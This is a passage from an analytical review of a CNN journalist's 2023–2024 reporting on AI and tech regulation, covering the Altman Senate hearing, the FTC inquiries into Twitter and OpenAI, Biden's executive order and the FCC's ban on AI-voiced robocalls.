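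The FTC later investigated whether Twitter was obeying its privacy order under Musk. In February 2024, FTC chair Lina Khan told House Republicans that Musk had almost violated the order but the company's data security employees had stopped him. Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024) reported that the investigation was still open. Khan cited Twitter's "history of privacy and security lapses", but the article did not connect the investigation to Zatko. His disclosure may have contributed to it, though Musk's takeover gave the FTC enough reason to investigate.

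In May 2026 Twitter's successor, X Corp., asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or end it in December 2026. The company argued that the order applied to a business that "no longer exists" and that everyone responsible for the underlying failures had left, according to the FTC (2026). In 2022 Twitter had instead told CNN that its compliance record spoke for itself. X Corp.'s request does not amount to admitting that Zatko was right, because the order settled the complaint about advertising.

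Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) argued in *EFF and Allies* that a change of name should not free the company from its privacy duties. X also argued that the order took engineers away from building AI products at its parent company, xAI. Senator Markey's office replied in a letter that privacy and security obligations "are not optional expenses". The FTC does not appear to have ruled on the petition yet.

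## AI regulation at CNN, 2023 to 2024

AI became a regular part of Fung's work in the spring of 2023, about six months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Over the following year he covered AI at the Senate, the FTC and the FCC. He gave his own judgement most fully in an analysis of the May 16, 2023, Senate hearing where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first testified to Congress.

### How Altman won over Congress

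Fung (2023) wrote in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* that Altman had "charmed the socks off Congress". Lawmakers of both parties had usually attacked executives in hearings on social media, but members of the Senate Judiciary Committee praised Altman. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, kept calling him "Sam" while using other witnesses' surnames. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, lost patience with a nuanced answer from Christina Montgomery of IBM but brightened when Altman gave him a list of proposals. Kennedy asked whether Altman might run a future AI agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

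Fung thought the difference arose because OpenAI had called for regulation and persuaded lawmakers that it was serious. The timing also helped, because neither the company nor its technology had yet suffered a prominent mishap. Altman left senators with less to expose by admitting that AI might eliminate some jobs and that people could use it to manipulate others on a large scale.

The evening before, Altman had spoken at a dinner for about 60 House members from both parties and shown them what ChatGPT could do. Fung's account of the dinner relied on one anonymous guest, who described the members as "riveted".

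Fung also pointed out that many lawmakers had come to see Section 230's protection for online platforms as a mistake. The committee's chairman, Dick Durbin, said he did not want to repeat that mistake. Altman told the senators that OpenAI, unlike social media companies, did not depend on advertising or try to maximise the time people spent on its product. Fung interpreted this as Altman offering Congress "a shot at redemption".

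Fung concluded that Altman "may have maneuvered himself into a privileged position of influence" over the rules for his own products. He noted that Congress had spent years criticising some of the biggest AI companies, including Google and Meta. He also thought Altman had used familiar Silicon Valley tactics, such as calling technology a neutral tool and inviting regulation.

Two of the people Fung quoted were more critical. One of them, Gary Marcus, a former New York University professor who testified beside Altman, warned that a new AI agency could lead to regulatory capture. But he also told the senators that the country probably needed a cabinet-level body for AI. Fung himself added that the warning could apply just as easily to Congress.

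Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, strongly objected to the dinner because it let the head of a company facing regulation put on a "magic show" for the people who would regulate it. "Politicians, like journalists, must resist the urge to be impressed," she said.

### Other accounts of the hearing

The Washington Post, Fung's former newspaper, described much the same reception. *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’*, by Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus, called it relatively warm and quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, as saying that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

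The Post paid more attention to what Altman had avoided. He sidestepped a suggestion that companies should disclose the data they use to train their models. He also would not promise Senator Marsha Blackburn that OpenAI would get artists' consent before training on their copyrighted work. Mentioning these evasions would have strengthened Fung's argument. Altman supported a future agency and safety tests, but he avoided commitments that could have raised OpenAI's costs immediately.

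Fung quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI was not an advertising business. The Post reported that when Booker asked whether OpenAI's chatbots would ever carry ads, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never." OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

The two articles also portray Marcus differently. Fung quoted his praise for Altman's sincerity and his warning about regulatory capture. Zakrzewski and colleagues included the praise but presented Marcus as Altman's sharpest critic. He had told the senators that OpenAI was now "beholden" to its investor Microsoft and that "humanity has taken a back seat".

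By suggesting that Altman had won Congress over in a matter of hours, Fung's opening understates how long OpenAI had been lobbying. According to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress and had shown ChatGPT to more than 20 of them at a breakfast in the Capitol. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, thought the "chummy" hearing showed how well such private events worked. She also blamed executives for spreading the idea that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand, because it shifted responsibility from elected officials to the industry.

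These accounts support Fung's reporting on Altman's access and the goodwill it earned. They are weaker evidence that Altman would shape the law, because the senators were not considering a bill.

### Altman in 2025 and the law since

Altman was still asking for strong oversight in February 2024, when Fung reported his call for a global AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He was more cautious about oversight when he next testified to the Senate, on May 8, 2025. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, a report for Fortune, Goldman (2025) quoted him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and found no references to AI safety in his testimony, compared with dozens in 2023.

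The setting explains part of the change, since the 2025 hearing was about competition with China and senators asked different questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* mockingly summarized it as "America. Innovation. Race. Beat China." But Altman chose what to put in his prepared testimony, and he used it to argue for more chips, data and power. The senators were as friendly as they had been two years earlier, though his requests were now quite different.

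As of December 2026, Congress has not created an AI agency or a licence for developing advanced models. It has passed narrower laws, including a 2025 act against publishing intimate images, including AI-made fakes, without consent. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, although much of the industry supported the ban.

Fung was therefore right about Altman's standing in Washington, but most of the federal rules he expected Altman to influence were never adopted. Marcus's warning remains untested, since there is no AI agency for the industry to capture. The evidence for Fung's version, in which the industry captures Congress, is mixed. Developers have avoided a general federal law, which is in line with what Altman asked for in 2025. But OpenAI did not get the licensing system it wanted in 2023, and the Senate's vote on state laws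 went against much of the industry. Party divisions and a change of president could have stopped a broad law even without Altman's influence.

### Microsoft's proposal for an agency

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a speech in Washington supporting OpenAI's call for a new agency. Fung wrote in *Microsoft leaps into the AI regulation debate* that the agency would license the development of the most advanced AI, and companies would have to meet testing, safety and disclosure rules. Smith also wanted "circuit breakers" that would let the operators of critical infrastructure or data centres shut down an AI system.

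IBM disagreed, arguing that existing agencies should regulate AI because each already understood its own sector. Under this approach, financial regulators would oversee a bank's use of AI to decide on loans. Microsoft's approach would add a new agency to oversee the company that built the underlying model. Fung presented this as a central question in the debate and did not say which side he favoured. He did comment on Microsoft's motives, calling the speech "equal parts product pitch and policy proposal" and telling readers that it showed how one of the industry's largest companies hoped to influence the rules.

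That September, Smith told a Senate subcommittee that a framework from Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley was "a strong and positive step" (Smith, 2023, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*). The framework included licensing and an independent oversight body. Hawley had warned at the Altman hearing four months earlier that the industry might capture a new agency, so proposing one was a change in his position, or at least his emphasis. Congress did not enact the framework.

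Smith had more success in asking President Biden to make agencies follow certain practices for managing AI risks when they bought AI tools. The practices came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Biden's executive order that October included safety standards for the government's own use of AI, though it did not adopt Smith's proposal in full.

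### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The Washington Post broke the story, and a person familiar with the matter confirmed to CNN that the document was genuine. Fung reported in *FTC is investigating ChatGPT-maker OpenAI for potential harm to consumers* that the agency asked how the company obtained its training data and how it dealt with "hallucination", the industry's term for a model producing false information. The agency also asked about ChatGPT's ability to make false or disparaging statements about real people, and about a March leak that exposed some users' chat histories and payment data.

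The FTC needed no new law for this, because it was relying on the same consumer protection powers it had used against Twitter over privacy. The FTC chair, Lina Khan, had argued that these powers already covered abusive uses of AI, since fraud is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses. Fung explained her argument and pointed out that OpenAI had publicly acknowledged some of its models' faults. Such disclosures could help a company answer a charge of deception, but they would not excuse careless handling of personal data.

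Fung called the inquiry "the clearest example yet of direct US government regulation of AI". This was too strong, because although OpenAI had to answer the FTC's questions, the agency had not accused it of breaking the law or ordered it to change anything. The FTC does not appear to have announced a resulting case against OpenAI or the end of the inquiry. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information for a separate study of chatbots that act as companions, with a focus on children and teenagers.

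### The Insight Forums and Congress's failure to act

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited executives, union leaders and civil rights advocates to teach senators about AI in nine closed sessions, which he called AI Insight Forums. More than 60 senators attended the first, on September 13, 2023. Fung reported in *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington* that, by Schumer's account, everyone present agreed in a show of hands that the federal government should oversee AI. Senator Maria Cantwell told reporters that the group had not discussed whether such oversight required a new agency, though several people suggested a larger role for NIST.

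Fung had to rely on prepared remarks and what people said as they left. He called the session the technology industry's "most significant opportunity yet" to influence the rules. He gave the critics plenty of space. Hawley called the event "a giant cocktail party" for the industry and objected to closing it to the public, while Schumer said privacy let senators hear unvarnished views. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators had to sit and listen without asking questions. Fung also told readers that CNN was among the publishers that had blocked ChatGPT from using their content, so his employer had a stake in the copyright dispute.

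Later guests were more specialised. For one forum, Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists the heads of the defence companies Anduril and Shield AI alongside a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union.

Schumer had promised legislation in "months, not years". Five months after the first forum, Fung reported in *AI could disrupt the election. Congress is running out of time* that people working on the legislation were losing hope of a broad bill that year. CNN had counted more than 170 bills mentioning AI in the previous year. Two unnamed congressional aides described a crowded Senate calendar and a House too divided to pass anything complicated. Paul Gallant, an analyst at the research firm Cowen, said nothing looked likely to advance.

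They were right, as no broad law followed the policy roadmap that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024. In December, Axios (2024) looked back on the high hopes lawmakers had brought to that Congress. Even a bill allowing people to sue over fake pornographic images of themselves, which the Senate had passed unanimously, was still pending in the House. West had warned in Fung's article that inaction could leave the problem to state legislatures, and several states, including California and Colorado, have since passed AI laws.

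### Biden's executive order

Biden acted without Congress on October 30, 2023, by issuing an executive order on artificial intelligence. Fung's colleagues Saenz and Liptak reported the order for CNN in *White House tackles artificial intelligence with new executive order*. Fung mentioned it in one sentence of his February 2024 article, contrasting it with Congress's slow progress.

The strictest rules in Biden's executive order applied to AI models that might threaten national security, the economy or public health. Under a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, developers had to tell the government about these models and share the results of safety tests. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* (2023) reported that the rules covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that experts expected to exclude nearly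 every AI service then available. The order also directed NIST to write standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and did not immediately replace it, as Axios (2025) reported. The requirement to share test results ended that day. Most of the order's other instructions were for agencies to write reports and guidance, much of which they had already finished. One expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded".

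### AI voices in robocalls

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call in which a fake Biden voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8 the FCC responded with a unanimous ruling based on a 1991 law. It was one of the few times in this period that a federal agency applied a binding rule to AI.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In *FCC votes to ban scam robocalls that use AI-generated voices*, Fung explained that the FCC had interpreted "artificial" to include voices made with AI. Callers now needed a person's consent before using one. The ruling took effect immediately, and the FCC (2024) said it would give state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning scams. Fung quoted two lawyers who welcomed the decision but doubted it would be enough. One wanted watermarks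 on AI-generated content and faster action from phone companies.

The FCC used other rules to punish those responsible for the New Hampshire calls. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In September the agency fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million for using a false caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025.

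That month the Supreme Court also decided that trial judges need not accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A defendant can now argue that the agency misread the law, and internet providers made a similar argument about net neutrality. The FCC's position looks safer here than it did on net neutrality, because "artificial" is an ordinary way to describe a cloned voice.

### Catastrophe, jobs, elections and fraud

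Only one of these six articles by Fung begins with catastrophic risk. His report on the first Insight Forum opens with Elon Musk, who had attended, telling reporters there was "some chance" that AI "will kill us all", though Musk thought the chance was low. The article then covers jobs, discrimination, copyright and the dispute over the forum. Elsewhere Fung mentions catastrophic risk briefly, as when he quotes Altman's warning that the technology could "go quite wrong" and notes a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons.

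Elections and fraud received much more space. Both are central to the robocall story, and the February article on Congress is mainly about elections. Jobs come up in most of the articles, but usually as one item in a list of worries. On competition, Hawley and Blumenthal worried about the power of large technology companies, while Smith wanted democratic countries to offer an alternative to China's approach to AI.

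This balance partly reflects the agencies' powers. The FTC could investigate a data leak and the FCC could act against a fake phone call, but neither had a law written to address dangerous AI models. Biden's executive order came closest to doing so, and Fung's colleagues covered it.

Fung made his strongest claim about harm in the February 2024 article, writing that AI was "already sowing chaos and confusion in US elections". His two examples were the fake Biden call and a fake recording of a Chicago mayoral candidate. Two incidents are weak evidence of "chaos", and Biden still won the New Hampshire primary. Fung quoted other people on whether AI could cause a catastrophe but did not give his own view.
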